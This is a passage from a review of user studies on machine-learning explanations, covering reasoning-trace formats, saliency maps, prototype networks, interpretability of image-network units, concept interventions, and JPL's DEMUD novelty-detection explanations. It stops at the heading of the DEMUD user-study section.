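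The model divides its solution into steps and gives each step's goal, the facts it relies on and its result. Readers should be able to check a step without remembering the others, and can click on it to see which earlier steps it depends on. If they find a mistake, they write a correction at that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and redoes the rest.

Schröppel tested the format with 80 people who checked a model's solutions to school-level mathematics problems. Of the 80, 37 used the new format and 43 saw ordinary traces. Each person checked two correct and two wrong solutions, so someone who accepted all four would be right half the time.

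| | New format | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |

The new format received significantly higher ratings for ease of use and usefulness than ordinary traces. The groups did not differ significantly in how many solutions they judged correctly, though the group given ordinary traces had the higher average. Schröppel tested the ratings only for differences in favour of the new format, which made a positive result easier to reach for the ratings than for judgement accuracy.

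Only 13 of the 37 people with the new format (35%) correctly recognised at least one of the wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces (56%). Schröppel did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, and with groups of this size it could be due to chance. But the new format was designed for finding mistakes, and nearly two-thirds of the people who used it accepted both wrong solutions. The group as a whole still rated it almost 6 out of 7 for usefulness.

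Traces in the new format were about three times as long as ordinary ones because each step repeats the context it needs. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure. The experiment had no group without a trace, so it does not show whether traces of either kind help people catch a model's errors.

### What practitioners do with explanations

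In all these experiments, the researchers chose the task and decided what counted as success. Interviews can show what people want explanations for when nobody has set them a task. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, most of them data scientists, at 20 companies about how interpretability came up in their work. The interviews took place before language models were in common use and mainly covered feature attribution and similar tools.

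These practitioners began working on interpretability before they had a model. They chose input features with business analysts so that the features would make sense to the people who later had to approve the model. At some banks, data scientists and auditors wrote a document at this stage explaining what each feature meant and why using it would not break the law. Once they had a model, the practitioners often looked past the most important features, which tended to be obvious. One interviewee was more interested in the features ranked around fifth or sixth, because they might include something new that the business could influence.

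Several interviewees had tried LIME and another attribution method, SHAP, and many felt uneasy about them. A data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed from run to run. He found SHAP more consistent, but would not say this made it good enough.

Some of the uses practitioners described would not show up in an experiment on accuracy. Bank employees wanted to know why a model had refused a loan so that they could turn the refusal into an approval. Doctors wanted to know which of a patient's characteristics they could change. An explanation might satisfy either group without making their decisions more accurate. Practitioners also had problems that no explanation of a single prediction addresses. They spent much of their time comparing successive versions of a model and had no established method for doing so. When a system went wrong after release, they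 first had to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in the software that supplied its data.

Interviews are much weaker evidence of whether explanations work. Hong and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and those people's contacts, so the interviews show that a practice exists but not how common it is. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. The interviewees were wary of interpretability tools, but Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues that found data scientists often misused such tools and trusted the results too much.

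Observing people at work can reveal things that neither an interview nor an experiment would. Before their experiment on fact-checking, Warren and colleagues asked five people to think aloud while using an early version of the system. In the first three sessions, people had to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. They often ignored the model's verdict and explanation because they could answer by reading the documents. For the last two sessions, the researchers instead asked people to decide whether to use the model's verdict, and gave them up to five minutes per claim. People then paid more attention to the system.

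The change made the experiment a better test of explanations, but it also means that the results come from people whom the task had pushed to use the model. Some of them might never have read the explanations otherwise. One participant wrote afterwards that the explanations sometimes helped them to "spot errors in the AI's logic". That may well have happened on some claims, but the groups with explanations accepted wrong verdicts about as often as the group without them.

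## Whether people can use explanations of image models

Most of the experiments described so far used words, numbers or curves, but explanations of image models usually include pictures, which can seem clear even to someone who has misread them. With image networks, researchers can also test whether people can tell what a single part of a network responds to, which the earlier experiments did not cover.

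### How the explanations are made

Researchers can produce saliency maps in several ways. For images, LIME hides patches of the photograph, records how the network's output changes, and fits its linear model to the results. GradCAM takes the grids of values that a late layer computes for the photograph, weights each grid by how strongly it affects the score for one class, and adds them up.

A prototype network's explanation comes from the steps it uses to classify an image. The network learns small patches, each typical of a class, from the training photographs. To classify a new photograph, it finds the region most similar to each patch and adds up the weighted similarity scores. The explanation shows the patches with their matching regions.

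Other explanations concern a unit, which is a part of a layer. For each image, a unit produces one number or one grid of numbers, called its activation. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can run many photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations. They can also create an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the activation, with constraints that make the result look more natural. Finally, a program can describe the unit in a short phrase, for example by finding which words on a list best fit its activations, or by having a language model describe the images that activate it most.

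### Comparing explanations with people's own markings

A saliency map can be evaluated by comparing it with the regions that people consider important. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016), a WHI workshop paper, did this for networks that answer questions about photographs. About 800 crowd workers saw blurred photographs, each with a question and its answer, and used the mouse to sharpen the regions they needed to answer the question. They produced maps for almost 60,000 photograph-question pairs. As a check, other people answered the questions from the partly sharpened photographs and got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened regions contained most of what people needed.

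Each network in the study computes an attention map, which sets how much each region of the image counts towards the answer. Das and colleagues divided the maps into 14 × 14 grids, ranked the cells from most to least important, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Maps from different people had an average correlation of 0.62, while the best network's maps had a correlation of 0.26 with those from people.

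A third kind of map shows why this comparison cannot measure faithfulness. It came from a model that predicts where people look in a photograph when they have no question to answer. Its correlation with people's maps was 0.50, almost twice that of the best network, although it contained no information about the network or the question. Even a map that was just brightest in the middle reached 0.46, because the objects people ask about tend to be near the centre. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that resembled this central one, the best network's correlation fell to 0.11 and the eye-movement model's to −0.06. The network's maps therefore still resembled people's slightly, beyond what the central bias explained.

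In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten people to each outline the part of 100 photographs that mattered most for recognising the object. They then compared the combined outlines with LIME's explanations of a widely used image classifier. About 39% of the area LIME highlighted was inside the outlines (a precision of 0.39), and LIME highlighted about 58% of the outlined area (a recall of 0.58).

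Mohseni and Ragan took the low precision as a sign that LIME highlights irrelevant regions. But the network may have used those regions, as in the example of huskies recognised by the snow behind them. A program that traced the cat in every photograph without using the network would score almost perfectly. The benchmark also needs no new participants once the outlines exist, so it gives later methods a functionally grounded score, despite the term "human-grounded" in its title. Comparisons like these are more informative when researchers have other evidence that a map is faithful, because a mismatch then suggests that the network uses different evidence from people.

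### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people recognise a model's mistakes. It compared GradCAM, a post-hoc method, with three networks designed to be interpretable. BagNet collects evidence for each class from small regions of the photograph, shows it as a heat map, and predicts the class whose map has the highest total. ProtoPNet has ten prototype patches for each of 200 bird species. ProtoTree arranges its patches in a decision tree and checks at each step whether a patch is present in the photograph.

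The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, 950 people in total. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, whose species few people can identify. The researchers left out the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They also tested GradCAM and BagNet on photographs of everyday objects.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct, so guessing would give 25%. The table shows how often participants accepted a prediction in the first task and chose the correct class in the second.

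| Method and photographs | Accepted, prediction right | Accepted, prediction wrong | Chose correct class, prediction right | Chose correct class, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
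| GradCAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already believes or has been told. But the experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust, because it had no group without explanations. Such a group was left out because, without class names, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People who tend to accept whatever a computer suggests would produce similar figures. Heat maps with randomly chosen highlights, like those in the experiment on hotel reviews, would have helped to show whether the trust came from the explanations or from this tendency.

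The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions is stronger evidence, because a general tendency to say yes affects both equally. For birds, the gap was about 18 percentage points with BagNet and 20 with ProtoPNet, but only 5 with GradCAM and 3 with ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's explanations thus gave some indication of whether a prediction was right, though participants still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

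Participants shown GradCAM's heat maps did much better in the distinction task when the network was right. Kim and colleagues also asked them which class they thought the network had predicted. When the network was wrong about a bird, the heat maps helped participants identify its prediction, which they did 53.6% of the time, but not the correct class, which they chose 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

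BagNet's results show that people may be unable to read even an explanation that is faithful by construction. BagNet adds up the evidence in each class's heat map and predicts the class with the highest total. Participants who saw these maps identified the predicted bird only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps for the leading classes probably looked too similar for people to tell by eye which had the highest total.

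Prototype networks, which Rudin had pointed to as an alternative to black boxes for images, have a different problem. Anyone can follow the arithmetic once the similarity scores are given, but people disagreed with the scores. Participants' own ratings of how similar the pairs looked had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores, and there was no significant relation for ProtoPNet either. Participants did not seem to have trouble with the decision tree itself, since they correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree.

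The researchers had already simplified both prototype methods. ProtoTree takes up to ten steps through a tree of 511 decisions. This had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions. The full explanations might have been harder to use.

Participants rated their understanding of the methods at 3.7 out of 5 before the task and 3.8 after it, then lowered it to 3.5 when they learned their scores. Even so, they said on average that they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people would give up accuracy for explanations that had barely helped them catch errors.

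### What a single unit responds to

Forward simulation can also test whether people understand a single unit, by having them predict its activation instead of the whole network's output. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The units came from GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014.

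The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without any example images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% of the time with photographs. People familiar with such networks did no better than those who were not. Performance did not differ significantly between randomly chosen units and units picked because they seemed easy to interpret.

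These results count against using synthetic images to show people what a unit does, because synthetic images were less useful than photographs and take more work to produce. The test may favour photographs because the items people had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users want to know how a unit responds to natural images. They also designed the task to make performance as high as possible, using test photographs from the two extremes of each unit's activations. Participants' scores are therefore close to an upper limit, and the researchers admit they were often surprised that participants found the right answer.

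In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task to test whether larger networks were easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers set by training) to one with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. At least 63 crowd workers judged each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

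People scored about 80% for every network when the examples were photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, so the evidence that interpretability declined is weaker than the evidence that scale did not improve it. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers could test them.

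The scores depended heavily on the choice of test photographs. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme test photographs, beginning with the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder one. People had learned what activates a unit most, but this helped them much less in predicting its response to other images.

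Some of the 80% may not reflect even that much understanding. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, an older design, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could often work out which photograph resembled the weakly activating examples and choose the other.

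In the original study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, the gains are about 23 and 27 percentage points, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. The gap is small either way, and knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is also knowledge about it. Still, the result shows that people may not understand two networks equally well even if they score the same on both.

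Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, participants saw examples of what activates a feature and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of individual units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. After quality checks, the researchers had about 13,400 responses from 377 people for six vision transformers.

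Two of the networks had been trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many later uses. The larger network trained on labelled images had a median score of 86 out of 100 on the clicking task, while the four foundation models, which are about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. People's descriptions of that network's features also fitted the images better and agreed more with one another. People described DINOv2's features most confidently, but it had the lowest clicking score. A network's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its features were.

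The clicking score also has weaknesses. The correct location comes from a saliency map, so an error in that map counts as a participant's error, although a second mapping method gave broadly the same order. The researchers set a score of 50 at the feature's average activation in the photograph, so a random click would not necessarily score 50 on average. If a feature is active in a small region and 80% of pixels lie below the average, a random click would score about 35 on average. Colin and colleagues also selected features by their importance for recognising ImageNet's object categories, which may favour networks trained to name categories.

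### Describing a unit in words

People who see only the images that activate a unit most strongly may accept an inaccurate description of what it responds to. Suppose a unit responds strongly to golden retrievers, moderately to other dogs and not at all to other animals. The 15 images that activate it most strongly may all show golden retrievers. People who see only these images and rate how well a description fits them would accept "golden retriever", "dog" and even "animal". But "golden retriever" omits the weaker response to other dogs, and "animal" wrongly implies that cats activate the unit.

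Earlier studies had usually tested descriptions in this way. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that such a test measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description fits. It does not check whether other images that fit the description activate the unit. They instead calculated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the described thing across a collection of 50,000 photographs:

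ρ = average of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation for photograph i, cᵢ is 1 if the description fits the photograph and 0 otherwise, ā and c̄ are their averages, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. "Animal" would get a low score because it fits thousands of photographs that don't activate the unit.

Only people can judge whether a description fits a photograph as people understand it, but having three workers check every photograph would cost about $600 per description. The researchers therefore used each unit's activations and SigLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image, to select the photographs likely to affect the result most. They then weighted the answers to correct for this selection.

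The test covered five methods and 100 randomly chosen units in each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. Two workers checked 90 photographs for each description, and checking all 1,000 descriptions cost $720. The table compares the average correlations based on people's answers with those from an automatic version, which used SigLIP instead of people to check whether each description fitted the photographs.

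| Method | ResNet-50, people | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, people | ViT-B/16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.151 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.123 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.077 | 0.134 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.067 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.150 |

Linear Explanations, which chooses the concept that best fits a unit's whole range of activations, came first in every comparison. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models to write more detailed descriptions, but did no better than the simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these descriptions are often too specific because both methods concentrate on the strongest activations. Even the best scores are low, partly because workers make mistakes and partly because one short phrase cannot cover everything a unit responds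 to.

For ViT-B/16, people and SigLIP ranked the five methods in the same order. For ResNet-50, the first and last places also matched, but Describe-and-Dissect ranked second with people and fourth with SigLIP. The margins of error are large enough that some of the middle places could be due to chance.

The agreement is not fully independent, because the winning method used SigLIP to choose its descriptions and SigLIP also helped select the photographs that people checked. The researchers chose the five methods for their high automatic scores, so the experiment does not show whether people would also have rejected the methods that SigLIP ranked lower.

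The researchers calculated the probability that a description fitted a photograph from the workers' answers, the workers' error rate of about 13%, and a starting estimate. The table uses a starting estimate of 1% for every photograph, which keeps the human figures closer to what people said. A second analysis used SigLIP's estimates instead. Two yes answers raise a 1% estimate only to about 31%, but they raise a 50% estimate to about 98%. With SigLIP's estimates, the ranking of methods for ResNet-50 matched the automatic one, except that two nearly tied methods changed places.

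This experiment tests faithfulness, meaning whether a unit's description, as people understand it, matches what the unit does. The workers checked photographs and never had to predict a unit's activation from its description, so their answers do not show whether the description helps anyone understand a network.

### Concepts that people can correct

A concept bottleneck model first estimates the probability that each of a set of named concepts is present in an image, then predicts the label from those estimates alone. Users can see the estimates behind a prediction and edit them to find out how the prediction changes. Researchers call such an edit an intervention.

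Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with experts and lay people. The experts were 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with experience in dermatology, who each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly. All the experts could see the concepts and change them with sliders, and half also had saliency maps.

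The experts were right 78.3% of the time, more often than the model alone. But no group worked without the model or without explanations, so this figure does not measure how much the concepts contributed. Experts who saw saliency maps scored 81.7% and those who did not scored 75.0%, but with six people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant.

Experts agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 65.6% of the photographs where they changed a concept and 81.8% of those where they did not. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped people adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. But the experts could equally have changed concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis.

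The 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack, the first without a model. The model recognised the cards, reported concepts such as the total value of the player's hand, and recommended a move. Half the participants had a model whose recommendations were 98.9% accurate in testing, and half had one that was 81.3% accurate. The study did not randomly assign participants to use the sliders, but it did compare groups with and without concepts.

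People who saw the better model's concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people who saw only its recommendation. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The improvement across both models was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but each group had just 13 people, and the researchers tested only for an improvement. A test for a difference in either direction would not have been significant at the usual threshold. People using the better model could have scored higher by copying every recommendation.

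Being able to change the concepts with sliders did not significantly improve people's moves. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them. On turns when they did, they agreed with one of the model's recommendations 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% on other turns. Changing a concept could change the recommendation, and agreement with either the original or the changed version counted. Players agreed with the original recommendation about equally often whether or not they used the sliders, so the increase probably came from recommendations that changed to match the players' choices.

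### Automatic measures compared with people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, so researchers have a strong reason to want an automatic substitute. Several common automatic measures for saliency maps are based on whether the highlighted area falls on the object. Kim and colleagues calculated three of these for GradCAM and found almost no correlation with people's confidence in the predictions and no meaningful relation to their choices among four classes.

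Another approach is to show a network only the pixels that an explanation marks as important and measure how accurately it classifies what is left. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), Biessmann and Refiano showed people and a network partly hidden photographs of facial expressions. When more than 45% of the pixels were visible, people made no mistakes, while the network was right only about 60% of the time. The choice of explanation method clearly affected people's accuracy but affected the network's less, so the network's accuracy was a poor guide to which explanations were useful to people.

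The developers of concept bottleneck models tested interventions automatically by replacing wrong concept estimates with the true values, which made the final labels more accurate. When people made the changes in the study by Furby and colleagues, the final labels did not reliably become more accurate. The experts' changes often made the concepts more accurate without improving the diagnoses, and players' changes made the better Blackjack model's recommendations worse. Only the weaker Blackjack model's recommendations sometimes improved.

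Researchers have also looked for properties of a unit that predict how well people understand it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two properties, being active in only one small area of an image and being active for few images. Neither reliably predicted people's scores. Colin and colleagues found that networks whose features are active in smaller areas tend to be easier to interpret, but they compared only six networks. Both findings can hold, because a property that differs between networks may not predict which units within a network people will understand.

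Measures based on the similarity between images have done better. Colin and colleagues report that Zimmermann and co-authors later automated the two-photograph task by calculating how similar the images would look to people, and that the results correlated with human scores. But people gained some of their points by elimination, so the automatic measure may reward elimination too.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score for how similar the images that activate a unit are, and checks it against crowd workers' answers to 1,000 questions about which of two units had more similar images. When the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, people agreed with the score only 55.7% of the time, little better than chance. When the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, they agreed 93.5% of the time. The score can therefore distinguish a unit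 that responds only to koalas from one that responds to unrelated objects, but a small difference in scores is a poor predictor of which unit people would find more consistent.

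## Explaining why an image is new: the DEMUD studies

Scientists also use machine learning to choose which images to look at. A sky survey or a long rover mission can produce millions of images, more than anyone can view. Novelty detection ranks them by how much they differ from images that people have already viewed or the program has already processed, so that a person can start with the most unusual. Some of these turn out to be discoveries, and others are damaged files or pictures of part of the rover.

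Viewers cannot tell from an image's high rank what is new about it. A geologist who receives a photograph of ordinary-looking ground may not know whether to examine the colour, the texture or a small object in the corner. The geologist cannot compare it with the rest of the archive either, because nobody has seen the rest. A group led by Kiri Wagstaff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has worked on explaining such selections since 2013, and in 2019 it tested the explanations on nearly 300 people.

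### How DEMUD selects an item and explains it

*Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD* (Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues, 2013) introduced the DEMUD algorithm, short for Discovery through Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data. "Uninteresting" mainly means already seen. DEMUD models the items it has selected so far, then selects the remaining item that this model reproduces worst.

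It builds the model by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation that finds the directions in which a set of items varies most. The model consists of the items' average, μ, and a matrix U that holds the k most important directions. To reproduce an item x, DEMUD subtracts the average, keeps only the part that lies along those directions, and adds the average back. The score is the distance between the item and its reconstruction:

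R(x) = ||x − (UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ)||

DEMUD selects the item with the highest score and shows it to the user with the residual, which is the item minus its reconstruction. It then adds the item to the model, updates μ and U, and rescores the remaining items. For the first selection, when the model is empty, it uses an SVD of the whole collection.

Suppose each item has two features, the average is μ = (1, 1), and the model has one direction, U = (1, 0). For the item x = (3, 4), subtracting the average gives (2, 3). Only the 2 lies along U, so the reconstruction is (3, 1), the residual is (0, 3) and R = 3. The residual shows the user that the second feature is 3 higher than in the model's reconstruction. The item (6, 1) is further from the average (5, compared with about 3.6), but the model reproduces it exactly, so its score is 0. After DEMUD adds (3, 4) to the model, the model can use a second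 direction, if k allows one, to reproduce similar items, which then rank lower.

The residual is faithful by construction, because its length is the score. How readable it is depends on the features. Wagstaff and colleagues began with features that specialists already use. In a set of 214 glass fragments, described by refractive index and chemical content, DEMUD first selected a piece of container glass with 5.4 percentage points more potassium than the model's reconstruction. Its second selection, a piece of window glass, had 9.2 points more calcium and 6.1 points less potassium than its reconstruction. The low potassium was unusual only in comparison with the first fragment. DEMUD found all six types of glass in 8 selections. The best earlier method needed 15 selections and required a person to label each one.

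In a spectral image of Mars divided into 26,500 patches, DEMUD usually found magnesite, a mineral that forms in the presence of water, on its fifth selection. Only 18 patches contained it. Random selection needed 1,472 tries, and ranking patches by their distance from the average needed 7,227. The residual was large at two wavelengths that identify magnesite and small at a third where the whole scene absorbs light. It was also large across a range where the patch differed only in brightness, so the user still had to know which differences revealed the mineral.

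One test measured whether the explanations helped a person classify spectra. A scientist who worked with ChemCam, an instrument on the Curiosity rover that fires a laser at rocks and records the light they give off, sorted 20 laboratory spectra into eight kinds of material. The scientist did this first without explanations and then with explanations that marked the wavelengths with the largest residuals and named the elements responsible, for example more manganese and less iron than expected. Accuracy rose from 25% to 50%.

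All of the improvement came from the first ten spectra, on which the scientist went from four right to nine. On the last ten, the scientist got one right both times. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest that the early spectra may have been easier, that their explanations may have shown larger differences, or that the scientist grew tired. Seeing the same spectra a second time could also have helped, and nobody repeated the task without explanations to check. The only participant was a specialist doing something close to real work. The image studies that followed had no such test.

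### Turning feature vectors back into pictures

Wagstaff and Lee (2018) applied DEMUD to photographs in *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets*, a WHI workshop paper. Pixels worked badly as features because a small shift in position or lighting changes almost every pixel without changing what the photograph shows. They instead used feature vectors from the last three layers of CaffeNet, a neural network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The first two of these layers, fc6 and fc7, each produce 4,096 numbers, and the final one, fc8, produces one number for each class.

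DEMUD can process these vectors like any others, but a geologist can't interpret a residual of 4,096 unnamed numbers. Wagstaff and Lee therefore used a second network, which other researchers had trained to predict a photograph from its feature vector. They gave this network DEMUD's reconstruction and residual, and it produced one picture of the expected content and one of the new content. Some newer methods instead use sparse autoencoders to find features that people can name.

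For example, DEMUD selected a daisy from a collection of yellow objects. In a later version, the picture of the reconstruction looked like a pile of lemons, which match the daisy's colour but not its structure. The picture of the residual showed the flower's dark centre and the fine lines of its petals, with little yellow.

A more useful example came from 6,712 images taken by Curiosity. DEMUD's second selection was an ultraviolet sensor on the rover, photographed on the 36th Martian day of the mission. Its 13th selection was the same sensor 772 Martian days later. The picture of the residual was distinctly redder because the sensor was covered in dust. DEMUD had no information about dates and selected the clean and dusty views as two extremes. The explanation highlighted the change in colour, but the researchers used their knowledge of Mars to identify the cause, which someone without that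 knowledge might have thought was the lighting.

The pictures may be less faithful than the residuals they are based on. The second network learned from the feature vectors of whole photographs, but a residual is the difference between two vectors, and possibly no photograph would produce it. In *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, Lee and Wagstaff (2019) tried an improved network that drew sharper pictures, but it sometimes returned blank or unreadable images for residuals.

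CaffeNet sets negative values to zero after fc6 and fc7, but a negative number in a residual means the image has less of something than expected, so they trained a new version of the second network on values recorded before that step. For fc6, they also added the same amount to every number in the residual so that its average matched that of the reconstruction. They got readable pictures with these changes but did not test whether the details in a picture corresponded to the numbers in the residual. Some details could come from what the second network had learned about how photographs usually look.

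Lee and Wagstaff called the extended system DEMUD-VIS. They describe DEMUD itself as inherently interpretable and the pictures as an additional post-hoc step.

### Measuring how quickly a method finds new classes

Both image papers measured discovery without human participants. The researchers used collections in which every image had a class label, hid the labels from DEMUD, and counted how many different classes it had found after each selection. If Cᵢ is the number of classes found after i selections, c is the total number of classes, and t is the number of selections, the score is

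nAUCₜ = 100 × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₜ) / (1 + 2 + … + c + c(t − c))

The denominator is the total for a perfect method, which finds a new class with every selection until it has found them all. Suppose there are three classes and a method makes five selections. If the second and fourth selections repeat earlier classes, its running count is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, which adds up to 9. A perfect count would be 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, which adds up to 12, so the method scores 100 × 9/12 = 75.

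The score depends heavily on how many selections are counted. After 20 selections, the same method would have 54 out of a possible 57, a score of about 95, although it found the classes no faster. This helps to explain why random selection scored so high in one test in the 2018 paper. The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with 50 from each of 20 classes. Random selection scored 96.35, while DEMUD scored 96.27 with fc6 and 98.55 with fc8. When every class is common, random selection soon finds them all, and counting over 300 selections leaves little room for any method to do better.

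Classes are harder to discover when some are rare. Wagstaff and Lee made a second collection in which ten of the 20 classes had only one photograph each. DEMUD with fc8 scored 81.98 and random selection scored 63.94. The Mars images were also unbalanced, with between 21 and 2,684 images in each of 25 classes. DEMUD with fc7 scored 92.75 on these images and random selection scored 76.33. CaffeNet was trained on photographs taken on Earth and labelled many of the Mars images as vipers or worms, but its feature vectors still separated the images well enough for DEMUD to find all 25 classes within 300 selections.

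Updating the model after each selection mattered too. In the 2018 paper, Wagstaff and Lee also ranked the Mars images once, using an SVD of the whole collection, and this ranking scored 70 to 76 with the same feature vectors. In 2019 the corresponding scores were only 36 to 47, but that comparison was unfair to the single SVD. Lee and Wagstaff kept as many of its directions as possible, so it could reproduce every image almost exactly, and the remaining errors were hardly any use for ranking.

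These benchmarks do not count the detection of a change within a class. When DEMUD selected the image of the dusty sensor, its class count did not rise, although a planetary scientist would probably find that image more interesting than the first view of another rover part.

### Clear pictures or better discovery

Wagstaff and Lee presented the 2018 results as evidence that interpretability need not reduce performance. They wrote that explainable results were available "in tandem with the best discovery performance" for finding novel images. However, they illustrated the advantage of feature vectors over pixels with a picture from fc6, which had the lowest discovery score of the three layers on all three 2018 benchmarks.

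In 2019, Lee and Wagstaff compared pictures from the three layers and found a trade-off between discovery performance and interpretability. Layer fc8 gave the best discovery scores, but its reconstruction of one photograph was a badly deformed school bus, and the residual was blurred. They used fc6 for the remaining examples because its pictures were the easiest to interpret, and they said its discovery performance was still better than that of most other methods. The table shows DEMUD's 2019 scores with each layer and with pixels.

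| Images (number of selections counted) | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 | Pixels | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, balanced (70) | 86.36 | 87.93 | 94.13 | 81.16 | 83.06 |
| ImageNet, unbalanced (300) | 69.09 | 72.32 | 84.08 | 69.38 | 63.46 |
| Yellow objects (36) | 89.84 | 84.13 | 93.33 | 61.27 | 79.19 |
| Mars (300) | 91.51 | 92.56 | 93.75 | 69.32 | 75.97 |
| Stonefly larvae (40) | 67.59 | 83.95 | 95.37 | 45.37 | about 80 to 89, estimated from class sizes |

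On the Mars images, choosing fc6 for its pictures lowered DEMUD's score by only about 2 points. On the unbalanced ImageNet collection, it lowered the score by 15 points, and DEMUD did slightly worse with fc6 than with plain pixels.

Using fc6 instead of fc8 slowed discovery most on the stoneflies, the ecological test. The collection has 1,362 microscope images of nine types of larva that even trained people find hard to tell apart. DEMUD with fc8 was almost perfect at finding the types, but an ecologist who used fc6 to get clearer pictures would probably have found them more slowly than by picking images at random. Lee and Wagstaff show a clear fc6 picture of pale markings on one larva, but no ecologist evaluated the pictures.

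Selecting images with fc8 and drawing the pictures with fc6 would not solve the problem. The pictures would show what was unusual in the fc6 features, which might not be why DEMUD selected the image.

### The user study

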